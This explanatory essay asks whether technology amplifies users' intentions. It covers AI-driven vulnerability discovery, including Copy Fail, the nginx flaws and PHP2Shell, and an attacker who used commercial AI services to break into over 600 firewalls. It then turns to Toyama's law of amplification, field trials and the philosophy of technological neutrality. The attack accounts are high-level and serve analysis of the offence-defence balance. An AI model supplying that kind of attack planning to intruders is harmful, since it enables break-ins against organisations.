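# Do technologies amplify their users' intentions? Neutrality, dual use and the offence-defence balance of AI

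## What the claim says and the questions inside it

People often say that technology amplifies intentions, meaning that a tool mainly enlarges what its users already want and are able to do. A printing press, for example, brings more readers to a preacher or a slanderer. A related idea is that tools are neutral, neither good nor bad in themselves, so only their uses deserve praise or blame. Both ideas are older than computers, but they matter in the debate over artificial intelligence (AI) because companies and governments now have to decide who may use systems that can help with a wide range of tasks, including break-ins and possibly weapons.

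### A flaw in Linux

A case from the spring of 2026 illustrates most of the difficulty. Taeyang Lee, a researcher at the security firm Theori, used an AI tool named Xint Code to search the source code of Linux, the operating system on a large share of the world's servers. According to Xint, the Theori platform that includes the tool, about an hour of scanning Linux's encryption code turned up a serious flaw. The flaw had been there since 2017, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nine-Year-Old Zero-Day Flaw in Linux Kernel Discovered by AI-Equipped Security Researcher*. Anyone who could run programs on a Linux machine, even from an ordinary account, could use the flaw, which became known as Copy Fail, to take complete control of the machine.

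According to a UCLA security notice (2026), the Linux security team received the report on 23 March, a fix went into the main Linux code on 1 April, and the public learned of the flaw on 29 April. Within 24 hours, a working program for taking over machines with it was on the code-sharing site GitHub, and by 30 April there were reports of real attacks. The US cybersecurity agency CISA then added Copy Fail to its list of flaws that attackers are known to use and told federal agencies to install the fix within two weeks. The damage at that stage seems to have been small. SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft had seen only limited activity, mostly people trying out the published program.

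So one hour of scanning gave the maintainers a chance to repair Linux and eventually gave intruders a way in. The mistake in the code was a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can use, and the program on GitHub was an exploit, a working means of using it. A vulnerability that the software's makers do not yet know about is called a zero-day, because they have had zero days to repair it. Copy Fail was a zero-day for about nine years. A vulnerability becomes an n-day after disclosure and remains one for as long as some machines lack the repair. N-days are dangerous because a repair in the main code protects nobody until the firms that package Linux ship it and administrators install it. Four weeks after the repair for Copy Fail existed, UCLA was still urging people to install it.

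By the autumn, finding vulnerabilities had become faster, but repairing them had not. Leano (2026), in *Disclosing an Internet Breaker*, describes how a colleague at Xint ran a newer version of the company's tool on 50,000 lines of nginx, a widely used web server program, without giving it any guidance. In 90 minutes it found four critical vulnerabilities, each of which would let a stranger run commands on the server. A language model then produced trial exploits for all four in under ten minutes. Xint reported its findings on 16 October, and the patch came out 34 days later, on 19 November. This is a vendor's account of its own product, so the speeds deserve some caution, but F5, the company that develops nginx, confirmed and patched the flaws.

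Nginx runs on 29.7 per cent of websites whose server software is identifiable, according to iTnews' *Nginx servers rootable through critical flaws, unpatched Linux kernel bug*, and nobody had reported attacks when the patches appeared. Other security teams, some of them also using AI models, had independently found some of the same flaws at roughly the same time, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Critical Vulnerabilities Found in NGINX*. If several security teams can find the same flaw within weeks of each other, attackers can presumably find it too.

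### Four questions in one phrase

Saying that AI amplified what Lee wanted, and then what the intruders wanted, mixes four questions: whether a tool increases what its user can do, whether the tool itself carries values, whether it helps attackers or defenders more, and whether it concentrates power or spreads it. Answering one does not settle the others.

Tools let people do more almost by definition, so the substance of the amplification thesis lies in two stronger claims. The first is that extending people's abilities is the *main* effect of a technology. The second is that users already have their aims, which the tool serves without changing. Uplift, the usual measure of the added ability, is how much more a person can achieve with a tool than with the best alternative they would otherwise have.

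Measuring uplift is hard because it requires knowing what people could have done without the model. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers at the AI company Anthropic with no formal security training asked its Mythos Preview model to find a serious vulnerability overnight, and had a complete, working exploit by morning. That looks like a great deal of uplift, but it is an anecdote from the model's maker, and nobody recorded what the same engineers could have done with a search engine and a week to work. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an uplift study as one that makes this comparison, between people who have the model and a baseline such as people who have only the internet.

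Someone can accept a large uplift figure and still ask whether the tool carries values of its own. According to the neutrality thesis, which philosophers have debated for decades, a technology is neither good nor bad in itself, and only its uses can be judged. The thesis is easy to confuse with dual use, the property of an object, method or piece of knowledge that serves both beneficial and harmful ends. Dual use is common in software security. For example, a trial exploit lets a maintainer confirm that a reported flaw is real, but it also gives an attacker most of what he needs. Dual use can also apply to a whole model. Carlini and colleagues write that the improvements that made the model better at patching vulnerabilities also made it better at exploiting them.

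A technology can be dual use without being neutral. "Dual use" means only that it can serve both helpful and harmful ends. It may still be easier to use for harm than for good, and its makers' choices may push users towards either. A company that trains its model to refuse requests for exploits still has a dual-use model, but it has built into the product a judgement about which requests are acceptable.

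Whether a tool helps attackers or defenders more is a question about the offence-defence balance, which is the relative ease of carrying out and defending against a given kind of attack, for given actors. Later work defines the idea formally. According to Bengio and colleagues, when the balance shifts towards defenders, attacks become more expensive or do less harm. The balance can differ between defenders facing the same exploit. A cloud company with engineers on call could fix Copy Fail within hours, while a small school with one old server and a part-time technician might leave it open for months.

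A related term, distinguishability, means how easily an outsider can tell a defensive or civilian capability from an offensive one. A patch is plainly defensive, but an observer could not have told from Lee's scan alone whether he meant to report what he found or sell it. Infosecurity Magazine describes Theori as an "offensive security" firm, which in that trade means a company that breaks into systems so that their owners can fix them. Where distinguishability is low, a regulator has trouble banning offensive tools without also banning defensive or civilian ones.

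The remaining question is whether a technology centralises power, which means shifting it towards fewer actors, such as one state, one firm or one ruler. This can happen whichever side of the offence-defence balance gains. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview first to a limited group of industry partners and open-source developers so that they could secure important software before similar models became common. The plan helps defenders if it works, but it also gives Anthropic a good deal of say over whose software gets attention first.

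The opposite policy is to release an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter because its trained parameters (the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs) are public. Open release gives the capability to many more people, including thieves, and the developer cannot withdraw it. Concern for security and concern for the spread of power may therefore favour different release policies for the same model.

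### A tool that does what everyone asks

These questions can have different answers. Suppose an AI model has no leaning of its own, carries out every user's instructions faithfully and costs everyone the same. It would amplify intentions about as well as any tool could, but it might still favour attackers, for reasons that Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, set out in September 2026. Martin (2026) reported them in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*.

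Chismon argues that attackers can check their results more easily than defenders can. An attacker knows at once whether an exploit has worked, and automated systems do well when success is that clear. A failed attempt also usually does the attacker little harm. A defender often has no such signal and has to act on the live systems that the organisation depends on. A bad patch can cut off remote access for all staff, and a bad firewall rule can stop the business from working, which is the kind of harm the defender is meant to prevent. So a person has to weigh each defensive step and take responsibility for it, and the defender's AI has to wait for that decision while the attacker's AI continues.

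This argument does not depend on a fault or bias in the model. The imbalance comes from the differences between attacking and defending and from the organisations in which defenders work, so examining the model more closely would not reveal it. The argument is still a prediction, and by late September 2026 there was little evidence for it. Martin noted that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates, but that attacks had not risen comparably. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to have the advantage in the long run, though they allow that attackers may gain first.

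### Who makes the claim, and why

People who agree on little else support the amplification thesis. Developers who publish open-weight models argue that if a model helps its users do what they intend, and most people who download one want to write software or run a business, then wide release should do more good than harm, and honest users can use the same model to protect themselves. Critics of AI regulation argue that because the harm starts with the person, the law should punish the fraud or the burglary and not regulate the tool.

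Researchers who study technology in poor countries have used the idea more sceptically. The computer scientist Kentaro Toyama, who formulated a "law of amplification", used it to argue that computers cannot make up for a lack of will or skill in a school or clinic.

People who worry about mass-casualty misuse accept much of the same premise, and it alarms them. A tool that helps everyone do more also helps the rare person who wants to kill thousands, and other users' good intentions do not undo what that person does. AI companies have acted on a version of this worry. Bengio and colleagues report that several added safeguards to models they released in 2025, after tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons.

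These groups differ mostly in how they answer the other three questions. The case for open release holds only if defenders gain at least as much as attackers, or if the benefit of spreading power makes up the difference. The case against regulating tools requires that technology be close to neutral and that punishment after the fact be enough. The second condition is doubtful where a single successful attack could kill a great many people. Toyama's argument depends on none of these conditions. It is about whether amplification can do any good where there is little to amplify, and someone could accept it fully and still want strict controls on dangerous models.

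The question is urgent because AI systems can now do work that until recently required rare experts. According to Carlini and colleagues, by April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. In one test on known Firefox flaws, it produced 181 working exploits, while Anthropic's previous model had produced two in several hundred attempts. Anthropic had not trained it specifically for this. The skill came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and working unaided, which other developers are also pursuing.

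Attackers are exploiting the kind of flaws that AI tools now find. In October 2026 CISA confirmed attacks on a pair of flaws known as PHP2Shell (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell flaws exploited*). ITPro's *AI discovers another decade-old security flaw* describes PHP2Shell as one of a series of old vulnerabilities that researchers found with AI. *China-Linked Hackers Exploit PHP2Shell to Root Firewalls* (Arghire, 2026) reports that hackers linked to China had combined PHP2Shell with another exploit to take over firewalls, including two at an organisation affiliated with the US government.

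## How a technology multiplies what its users can do

Toyama developed his law of amplification after a series of disappointing projects. In 2004 he moved to Bangalore to help lead Microsoft's new research centre in India. He and his colleagues launched dozens of projects there that used computers and internet connections to improve schooling and reduce poverty, according to Bergstein's *Putting Technology in Its Place* (2015). Pilot projects often went well, but the team frequently could not repeat their success elsewhere, and in some schools the computers made things worse. GeekWire quotes Toyama as saying that, after more than 50 projects, he saw that the partner organisations' intent and capacity mattered much more than the technology's design.

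### The law and its corollary

*Technology as Amplifier in International Development* (Toyama, 2011) describes technology as a tool that "multiplies human capacity in the direction of human intent". Toyama presented the idea to general readers in his 2015 book *Geek Heresy*. He thinks that people who hand out computers to help the poor usually assume that technology adds a fixed benefit wherever it arrives, rather than multiplying the capacity already there.

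Suppose one school teaches at level 10 and another at level 2. If computers add 3 to each level, the schools end at 13 and 5, and the weaker school more than doubles its level. If computers multiply each level by 1.5, the schools end at 15 and 3, and the gap between them grows from 8 to 12. In this second case, a school at level 0 gains nothing, and computers help corrupt officials to be more corrupt.

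Technology therefore cannot replace missing capacity or will. Toyama admits that this is awkward for people in his field. A computer project in a poor village needs competent, well-meaning people before it can work, and places that have such people tend to find the technology they need on their own.

Toyama gives several reasons why people who are already well off gain more. They can afford better equipment, and companies design products for them. They can also do more with the same machine. He asks readers to imagine a university researcher and a very poor farmer, each with an internet-connected computer and 24 hours to raise money for charity. The researcher would raise far more, because of education, contacts and confidence that the computer did not provide. People also want different things from technology. When villages got computers, the main users were young men who played games and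 watched films, and few people took up the language lessons or accounting courses. Toyama does not blame them, and says office workers with smartphones behave in much the same way.

His most detailed evidence comes from telecentres, which are internet cafés that governments, charities and companies set up in poor communities to speed up development. Some supporters wanted one in each of India's 640,000 villages. A few did very well. One telecentre in south India reported that a video call with a university expert had saved a farmer's okra crop, worth over $100. But most could not cover their running costs of about $100 a month, and many closed within months or years. Those that lasted almost always had a devoted non-profit or a talented entrepreneur behind them.

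This pattern fits the law, but it is weak evidence because anyone looking back at a successful project can probably find a capable person who ran it. A better test is to measure people's ability before the technology arrives and then see who gains.

### Who gains most

A tool can have a widening effect, where the most able users gain most, or a levelling effect, where novices gain most. Toyama's law predicts widening. If the multiplier were the same for every user, only the absolute gap would grow. The stronger school in the example above would still be five times as good as the weaker one. But Toyama says that technology makes the rich *proportionately* richer, which requires the multiplier to grow with the user's ability.

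The largest test of the corollary took place in Peru, which bought about 900,000 cheap, sturdy laptops under the One Laptop per Child programme. *Technology and Child Development* (Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues, 2017) reports a randomised trial in 318 rural primary schools. After 15 months the programme had raised the number of computers per pupil from 0.12 to 1.18 but had not improved academic results or enrolment.

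Perhaps teachers needed more time. Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2025), in *Laptops in the Long Run*, therefore used ten years of records from 531 other rural schools, which the government had also assigned at random to receive laptops or not. They found no significant effect on academic performance, on completion of primary or secondary school, or on university enrolment, and some evidence that fewer pupils moved up a grade on schedule. An earlier version, *Laptops in the Long-Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2024), gives a sense of how little room this leaves for a hidden benefit. It rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, average gains above 0.05 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.03 in reading among second-grade pupils. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average, so these are very small gains.)

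The pupils became better at using the laptops, but they did no better on tests of reasoning and verbal fluency. More of their teachers had received training, yet the teachers' digital skills had not improved, and they made little use of the laptops in class. This is what the corollary predicts. But the trial cannot show widening, because it covered only poor rural schools and had no strong schools for comparison. The laptops' lack of internet access may also have been part of the problem. Cueto and colleagues cite a study by Lakdawala and others of Peruvian schools that did get the internet, where second-grade scores were 0.06 to 0.11 standard deviations higher after five years. That study was not a randomised trial, but it suggests that a better tool can raise scores in the same school system.

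A trial in Kenya compared strong and weak users. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, recruited 640 small-business owners and recorded their revenues and profits over three months. They then gave a randomly chosen group access to an AI adviser that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and answered questions over WhatsApp. The other owners received ordinary business guides, which almost nobody used.

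The published version of the study, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no significant effect on average. But owners whose businesses had been doing poorly did nearly 10 per cent worse because of the adviser, while those whose businesses had been doing well may have gained over 15 per cent. Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice. Otis and colleagues attribute the difference to which advice the owners followed. The weaker owners were especially likely to choose generic suggestions, such as cutting prices and advertising more, which can lose money if they don't suit the business. The stronger owners chose more specific suggestions, such as a new source of power during blackouts or a car-wash detergent that customers wanted.

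The gap widened, but the simple form of the law does not explain why the weaker owners *lost* money. They wanted to succeed, and multiplying a positive ability by more than one should not make anyone worse off. The broadcaster VOA describes a looser version of the law, in which technology amplifies the weaknesses of a setting as well as its strengths. That version fits the Kenyan result, but it would fit almost any other result too, so it is hard to test.

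In one study of customer support, an AI assistant narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger workers. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 support agents, most of them in the Philippines, at a large business software company. The company gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during live chats. On average, agents with the assistant resolved 15 per cent more problems per hour. Less skilled and less experienced agents resolved 30 per cent more, while the best agents gained very little speed and the quality of their work fell slightly. After two months with the assistant, new agents performed as well as agents with more than six months' experience who did not have it.

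Managers chose who got the assistant and when, so they might have favoured people who were about to improve anyway. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for this in several ways and still found gains. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later reported a randomised trial at the Chinese company Alibaba. The trial gave 2,895 of 5,940 recently hired support agents an assistant for four weeks in early 2024. The assistant diagnosed the customer's problem and drafted a solution. Agents who had it identified problems 8.2 per cent faster, and their ratings rose by 0.042 points on a five-point scale. Customers came back with the same problem as often as before.

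The weaker agents gained most, which supports the earlier finding. The top fifth of agents got worse, with lower ratings and more customers who had to return, and their decline accounts for some of the levelling. These agents used the AI less than others did and trusted it less, so over-reliance doesn't explain the decline. Ni and colleagues suspect that the AI disrupted the way they handled several chats at once, so that each customer waited longer for replies.

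The results in Kenya and in customer support may differ because the tools required different amounts of judgement from their users. The support assistants suggested replies that agents could send with little or no change. The developers of the assistant that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied also gave extra weight to top performers' chats in training, so the assistant passed on some of what the best agents knew. The Kenyan adviser gave the average owner nearly two dozen suggestions, and an owner without good judgement could easily pick the wrong ones. However, the studies also differ in country, type of work and measure of success, and all the AI systems in them date from 2023 or earlier.

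The customer-support results are also a problem for Toyama's corollary. An assistant that lets a two-month recruit work like a six-month one substitutes for some of the experience the recruit lacks. Toyama could reply that the company's best agents already had this capacity and the assistant only spread it. That seems a fair description of a support centre, but it is less reassuring when anyone, including people who want to break into computers, can buy a tool that contains other people's expertise.

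### Six hundred firewalls

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking person or small group broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in more than 55 countries. These devices control the traffic in and out of an organisation's network. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), published by Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, describes the attacker as having low to medium skill and relying on at least two commercial AI services. Amazon's investigators learned a great deal about the operation because the attacker had left plans, stolen data and source code on a publicly accessible server.

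The attacker got in without an exploit, by looking for firewalls whose management pages were open to the internet and trying common passwords on those that required only a password. AI helped turn this simple method into a large operation. It wrote programs to decrypt and sort the settings from each firewall, and others to map the networks behind them. It also produced step-by-step attack plans with time estimates and expected success rates. In one case, the attacker gave an AI service a complete map of a victim's network, including working passwords, and asked how to get into more machines. AWS says that so many custom tools would normally suggest a well-funded team of developers. At several organisations, the attacker stole the complete database of login credentials and also went after backup servers, which ransomware gangs often do before they lock a victim's files.

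But the attacker mostly failed at anything beyond the simplest attacks. When a victim had patched its software or closed the connections the attack needed, the AI's plan stopped working, and the attacker could not repair a failed exploit or invent another approach. In notes, the attacker described one victim's most important systems as "well-protected". In such cases the attacker usually moved on to an easier target.

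So AI seems to have replaced a lot of labour and routine skill, but much less of the judgement needed when a plan fails. This is only one case, though, and Amazon could not compare it with what the same people would have done without AI. Criminals were scanning for weak passwords long before language models existed. Investigators also see more of careless attackers than of careful ones, who may use AI better. The exploit that Mythos Preview built overnight for Anthropic's engineers suggests that the limits on unskilled attackers may not last.

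### Why good and bad uses need not cancel out

Amplification alone does not guarantee that a tool that helps everyone will do more good than harm, even though honest people far outnumber attackers. Discussing the slogan that people, not guns, kill people, Toyama accepts that violence requires human intent but adds that guns can magnify "latent hurtful intent" that would otherwise do less damage. Both sides of the gun debate can agree with this and still disagree about whether guns do more good than harm overall.

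This example uses invented numbers to show how harm can grow much faster than benefits. Suppose 100 million people have access to a tool, and 1 in 100,000 of them, or 1,000 people, wants to cause mass harm. If 1 in 1,000 of those people is competent enough to do it, there is one capable attacker. If the tool raises that share to 1 in 50, there are 20, although nobody's aims have changed.

The number of capable attackers rises so steeply because an attack requires a threshold of competence. Someone who can complete nine of the ten steps needed for an attack cannot carry it out until a tool helps with the tenth. If competence follows a bell curve, the share of people above a fixed threshold rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50 when everybody improves by only about one standard deviation. Most people would notice a useful but not dramatic improvement in their own work, while the number of capable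 attackers would grow twentyfold. A tool that narrows skill gaps by helping novices can therefore bring many more people over the threshold than one that widens those gaps by mainly helping experts, which adds few new attackers.

Some harms also require only one attacker to succeed, however many others fail. Suppose each capable attacker has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. With 20 attackers, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent.

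Finally, some damage cannot be undone. A bank can repay customers who lose money to fraud, perhaps out of the savings that AI brings to the rest of its business, and it can learn from each case how to prevent the next one. Nothing can compensate people who die in an attack, and if the first attack kills enough people, it may be too late to learn from it. Adding up the gains and losses makes more sense when harms are small and repairable, as with most spam and petty fraud.

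These conclusions depend on the example's numbers, and nobody knows the real ones. The example may overstate the danger, because people who want to kill at random may be less competent than average, and a tool that supplies knowledge does not supply materials, money or nerve. It may also understate the danger, because an easier method may tempt some people who would otherwise never have acted. Laboratory trials with novices can measure part of the effect on competence.

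The main reply is that most people are well-meaning and that the same tool strengthens defenders. In the example, 99,999,000 people do not want to cause mass harm, but they make nobody safer if they use the tool only to write better reports or run more profitable shops. Some of them have to use it to prevent this kind of attack, and it has to help them enough. To bring the overall risk back down to 10 per cent, they would have to cut each of the 20 attackers' chances of success from 10 per cent to about 0.5 per cent.

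That may be possible, because one good defence can stop many attackers at once. A patch blocks everyone who relies on the same flaw, and a vaccine can protect people whoever releases the virus. Investigators can also use AI to find attackers before they act. But the reply succeeds only if these defences are ready before the attack and reach the places that need them most. The firewall attacks show how hard the second condition can be to meet. Basic precautions, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login and keeping management pages off the public internet, would have closed the attacker's main way in, but the owners of more than 600 firewalls had not taken them. Organisations with better defences were spared because the attacker went elsewhere. Good local defences protect less when the harm can spread, as in an epidemic, because an attack on the least protected place can reach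 everyone else.

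## Whether technology is neutral

When a tool gives more would-be attackers the means to attack without changing anyone's aims, many people would still blame the attackers rather than the tool. The American National Rifle Association applies this idea to firearms in its slogan "Guns don't kill people, people kill people". According to Miller's *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, most philosophers of technology reject this neutrality thesis, although it remains popular with the public and technology developers. The philosopher Joseph Pitt has defended it most thoroughly.

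### Pitt's challenge

Pitt (2014), in *“Guns Don’t Kill, People Kill”*, holds that a value is a person's or group's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which motivates them to act. Bridges and rifles do not endorse anything, so anyone who believes that objects contain values should be able to show where the values are.

Pitt imagines looking for values in the plans of a road bridge. The plans show the bridge's height above the road, but this is just a distance, like the depth of the roadbed, and nothing in the drawing marks one as a moral choice and the other as engineering. An inspector of the finished bridge would find bricks and pavement but no values. Pitt also asks whose values an object would contain. The football stadium at Virginia Tech, his university, means prestige to the president, a step towards a professional career to the players, and everything good about the university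 to the students.

As Miller reconstructs Pitt's argument, objects could contain values in any interesting sense only if people could identify those values by examining the objects, and people cannot do this. On this view, calling a bridge racist is a figurative way of saying that whoever built it was racist. Stories about harmful technologies do not refute the argument, because Pitt can agree that the harm happened and still attribute the values involved to people.

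People who call technology neutral may mean that objects bear no responsibility for what happens (the moral reading), that they are neither good nor bad (the evaluative reading), or that they do not make any behaviour more likely (the causal reading). Pitt's argument supports the evaluative reading. The gun slogan is mostly about responsibility, but people also use it to suggest that the supply of guns makes little difference to the number of killings, a causal claim that needs separate evidence.

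### Whether objects can be responsible

Some philosophers do treat objects as moral agents of a kind. Kroes and Verbeek describe several such proposals in *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts*, the 2014 collection that includes Pitt's essay. One contributor, Allan Hanson, thinks the agent behind an action is the combination of people and things needed to carry it out. Verbeek has argued that a gun turns the person holding it into a potential gunman and the person opposite into a potential victim, so the agency behind a shooting belongs to the person and the gun together.

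Claims about what carrying a gun does to people are hard to check. Miller carried an M-16 rifle for about three years of military service and says it felt like a heavy broomstick. He contrasts this with Geoffrey Canada's experience of carrying a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx. Canada felt like a superhero and believed he would sooner or later have pulled the trigger.

Even if Canada's experience is typical, it does not make the gun responsible. Blaming someone normally assumes they could have understood the reasons against their action and held back, and a gun can do neither. Philip Brey, another contributor to the collection, suggests calling objects "moral factors" instead of moral agents, meaning that they affect how well or badly things go without being answerable for it. That seems the better description, and it is compatible with the moral reading.

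However, the moral reading supports less than its defenders may want. Kroes and Verbeek note that in traditional ethics, moral judgements apply only to agents and their acts. Calling a gun bad is then a category mistake, like calling a number heavy, but so is calling it neutral. Even if a gun can never be guilty of murder, it doesn't follow that shops should be free to sell it.

### Bridges, benches and tomatoes

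The best-known attack on neutrality is *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), in which the political theorist Langdon Winner argues that technical things have political qualities. One of his two arguments is that a design can settle a dispute between groups of people, often without anyone noticing. His main example is about 200 overpasses on Long Island's roads, some with as little as nine feet of clearance at the curb. Robert Moses, who directed much of New York's public building from the 1920s to the 1970s, supposedly had them built low to keep out buses, and therefore the poor and black New Yorkers who relied on buses to reach the beaches.

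The story may not be true. Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, calls it "counterfactual" and traces it to Robert Caro's biography of Moses, where it rests on two interviews, one with an engineer who had worked for Moses and one with a regional planner who noticed the low bridges and told Caro about them almost half a century after Moses gave the order. By 1998 the social science citation index listed 151 citations of Winner's essay and the book that reprinted it, and writers had added their own details as they repeated the story. Replying to critics in *Scams Cannot Be Busted*, Joerges (1999) denied that he had set out to disprove Winner's account. Historians still dispute Moses's motives, and it is unclear whether the bridges made the beaches impossible to reach by public transport.

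Winner's argument does not depend on Moses's bridges, though. Miller gives the example of city benches with high bars between the seats, which stop homeless people from lying down. A city council that passed a law against sleeping on benches would have to defend it in public, whereas most passers-by never notice the bars. Joerges has doubts about the bridges, but he accepts that a wall keeps people out and that few sociologists would dispute this.

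Winner also argues that some technologies require, or at least strongly favour, a certain form of authority. He thinks, for example, that nuclear power needs central control. Nobody has to intend this political result, and it doesn't depend on the details of one design. A community that wants the technology has to accept the organisation that comes with it. The strength of the argument depends on the evidence that no other organisation would work, which differs from case to case.

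Designs can also change who prospers without any such requirement. Winner discusses a mechanical tomato harvester that made sense only for farmers who grew a great many tomatoes. Those farmers could sell more cheaply, which lowered the market price, so small farmers without the machine had to pick more tomatoes by hand to earn the same amount. Tomato farming became concentrated in far fewer farms. Judging the harvester only by what its users did with it would miss its effect on the small farmers, who never used it. The short essay *On Guns and other Devices* similarly argues that a society where guns circulate freely is a different place to live, even for people who never touch one.

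### How a tool changes behaviour without changing aims

A defender of neutrality could reply that in all these cases people did what they already wanted to do. Morrow (2013), in *When Technologies Makes Good People Do Bad Things*, accepts this but argues that the causal reading still fails. He treats an invention as a way to reach a goal with less money, time, effort or unpleasantness. When one activity becomes less demanding in these ways than the alternatives, people tend to do more of it.

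His example is Iris, who loves musicals and lives three hours from New York. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Broadway show is worth 10 points to her, a show at her local theatre is worth 6, and each hour of travel subtracts 1. The round trip to Broadway takes six hours, which leaves 4 points, so she sees the local show. A fast train then cuts the journey to one hour each way. Broadway now leaves 8 points, so she goes to New York. The train changed what she did without forcing her or altering her tastes, and if many people are like Iris, the local theatre may close.

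Morrow suggests extending this model to people who have some wish to do wrong and some reluctance to act on it. Suppose a man would gain 10 points from a fraud but lose 7 to effort and 5 to guilt. He would end up 2 points worse off, so he stays honest. If a tool that writes convincing messages cuts the effort to 3, he comes out 2 points ahead, though his greed and his conscience have not changed. This makes it harder to predict a tool's effects by counting the people who now intend harm, since some people stay honest partly because dishonesty takes effort.

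Someone might still blame that fraud on the man's greed, so Morrow also looks for cases with no bad motives. He calls a preference "vicious" if people deserve condemnation merely for having it, such as a wish to hurt someone innocent. All other preferences are "minimally decent", including ordinary weaknesses like giving up on a diet. He then states the neutrality thesis in a form that is difficult to refute: an invention can do more harm than good only if its users have vicious preferences or do not know what they are doing. (He adds a matching condition for inventions that do more good than harm.)

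A simple argument for this version is that any harm comes from the user. A technology affects the world only when people use it or react to its possible use. If they cause harm knowingly, they must want something bad, and if they cause it unknowingly, the fault lies in their ignorance.

Industrial fishing shows the flaw in the simple argument. With traditional boats, a community could hardly overfish a large fishery. With industrial equipment it easily can, and everyone would be better off in the long run if everyone caught less. But a captain who holds back while the others do not loses income without saving the stocks. So each captain keeps fishing and the stocks collapse, although all of them knew this would happen and none wanted it. The simple argument assumes that anyone who knowingly contributes to a bad result must want it, which is false when one person's restraint would make no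 difference.

Defenders of neutrality can reply that refusing to sacrifice income for the common good is a vice. Morrow answers that most moral theories do not require people to make sacrifices that achieve almost nothing. He adds that even if it is a vice, nearly everyone has it, so blaming the harm on human selfishness would be like blaming people poisoned by an insecticide for being easy to poison. The second answer is stronger for practical purposes, because a government deciding whether to license a technology has to plan for the people who will actually use it.

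### Whether objects can be good or bad

Showing that objects change behaviour does not show that they are good or bad, since earthquakes change behaviour too. Kroes and van de Poel (2014), in *Can technology embody values?*, argue that designers can put a value into an object. They first concede to Pitt that no object is valuable through its physical make-up alone, regardless of how people relate to it. The question is then whether an object can have what they call an extrinsic final value, which is extrinsic because it depends on the object's relation to people and final because it is worth having for its own sake.

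They compare a knife with a sea dike. The function of a knife is to cut, which may serve health, as when it slices bread, or some quite different end. The function of a dike is to keep people safe from floods. Engineers design dikes to safety standards, and it is hardly possible to explain what a dike is for without mentioning safety. A speed bump is like the dike. A hygrometer, which measures humidity, is like the knife, because a museum may use it to protect paintings but that is not its function.

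Kroes and van de Poel argue that an object embodies a value if its designed features can help to achieve that value in suitable circumstances, and can do so because someone designed the object for that purpose. Good intentions are not enough, so a pacemaker that is likely to kill its patients does not embody concern for life. They also distinguish between the value designers intend, the value the object embodies and the value people realise by using it. A speed bump on a racetrack still embodies road safety, but the drivers there realise excitement instead.

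Relying on the designer's intention causes problems when nobody knows what it was. If Moses built low bridges to exclude black New Yorkers, the bridges embody racism on this account, but if he built them just as low for some other reason, they do not, even though they would stop the same buses. The philosopher Michael Klenk objects that, on such an account, people cannot identify an object's values by examining the object alone, and those values cannot change over time.

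Klenk proposes looking instead at what an object affords, meaning the actions it makes more likely in given circumstances. Whatever Moses intended, a low bridge makes a trip to the beach less likely for people who depend on buses. If most of those people later buy cars, the bridge excludes fewer of them, so its value changes even though the bridge is the same. This approach fits well with Morrow's model and gives investigators something to measure. It also locates part of the value in the circumstances rather than in the object, which is where Pitt said it was.

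Miller thinks that this dependence on circumstances does little to support Pitt's argument. A gun floating in outer space has no value, but arguments about guns are rarely about such cases. Money also depends on what people believe, yet it is an objective fact that a certain piece of paper is a five-dollar bill, even if one person in the shop disagrees. So even if a stadium means different things to different people, that does not show that it means nothing.

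Miller also rejects Pitt's demand that values be visible. The bars on a bench may work better because few people notice them. Investigators can often find the values, sometimes in design documents. Those for a computer game meant to teach girls to program listed autonomy and gender equity among its aims. Where no documents exist, Miller offers a test. An object embodies a value if one of its functions involves that value, if it needs certain physical features to perform that function well, and if nothing else reasonably justifies those features.

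The last condition is the most difficult. A city can say that the bars help elderly people stand up, and sometimes this is true. The test works best on features that have no other use, but designers who want to hide a feature's purpose can usually find another one to cite.

Some authors reject these arguments. *All Technology is Value-neutral* argues that only persons hold values and that critics should focus on the people who make and use technologies. But Pitt, who wrote the paper, agrees that technologies advance or undermine human values and that not all technologies are beneficial. Much of the remaining dispute is about what "embodying a value" means. Pitt is right that technologies embody no values if the phrase means holding a value as a person does. But many objects do embody values if it means that an object reliably serves some values at the expense of others, and that someone can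 discover this before the next person uses it.

Separating these readings of "neutral" helps make sense of the historian Melvin Kranzberg's first law of technology, which the consultancy Cutter quotes as "Technology is neither good nor bad; nor is it neutral." This would be a contradiction if "neutral" just meant "neither good nor bad". It is reasonable if the first half warns against judging technology as a whole and the second half means that technologies change what people do. The writer at Cutter leans towards neutrality but makes an exception for technology built in bad faith.

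### A knife, a nerve agent and a language model

A kitchen knife comes close to being neutral. It is not morally responsible for anything, and its function does not favour any particular moral value. Stabbing is easier with a knife than with bare hands, so the causal reading of neutrality is false even here, but almost everyone who wants a knife already has one, so one more on sale changes very little. The maker still has some choice, because a knife with a rounded tip chops vegetables about as well as a pointed one and is much worse for stabbing.

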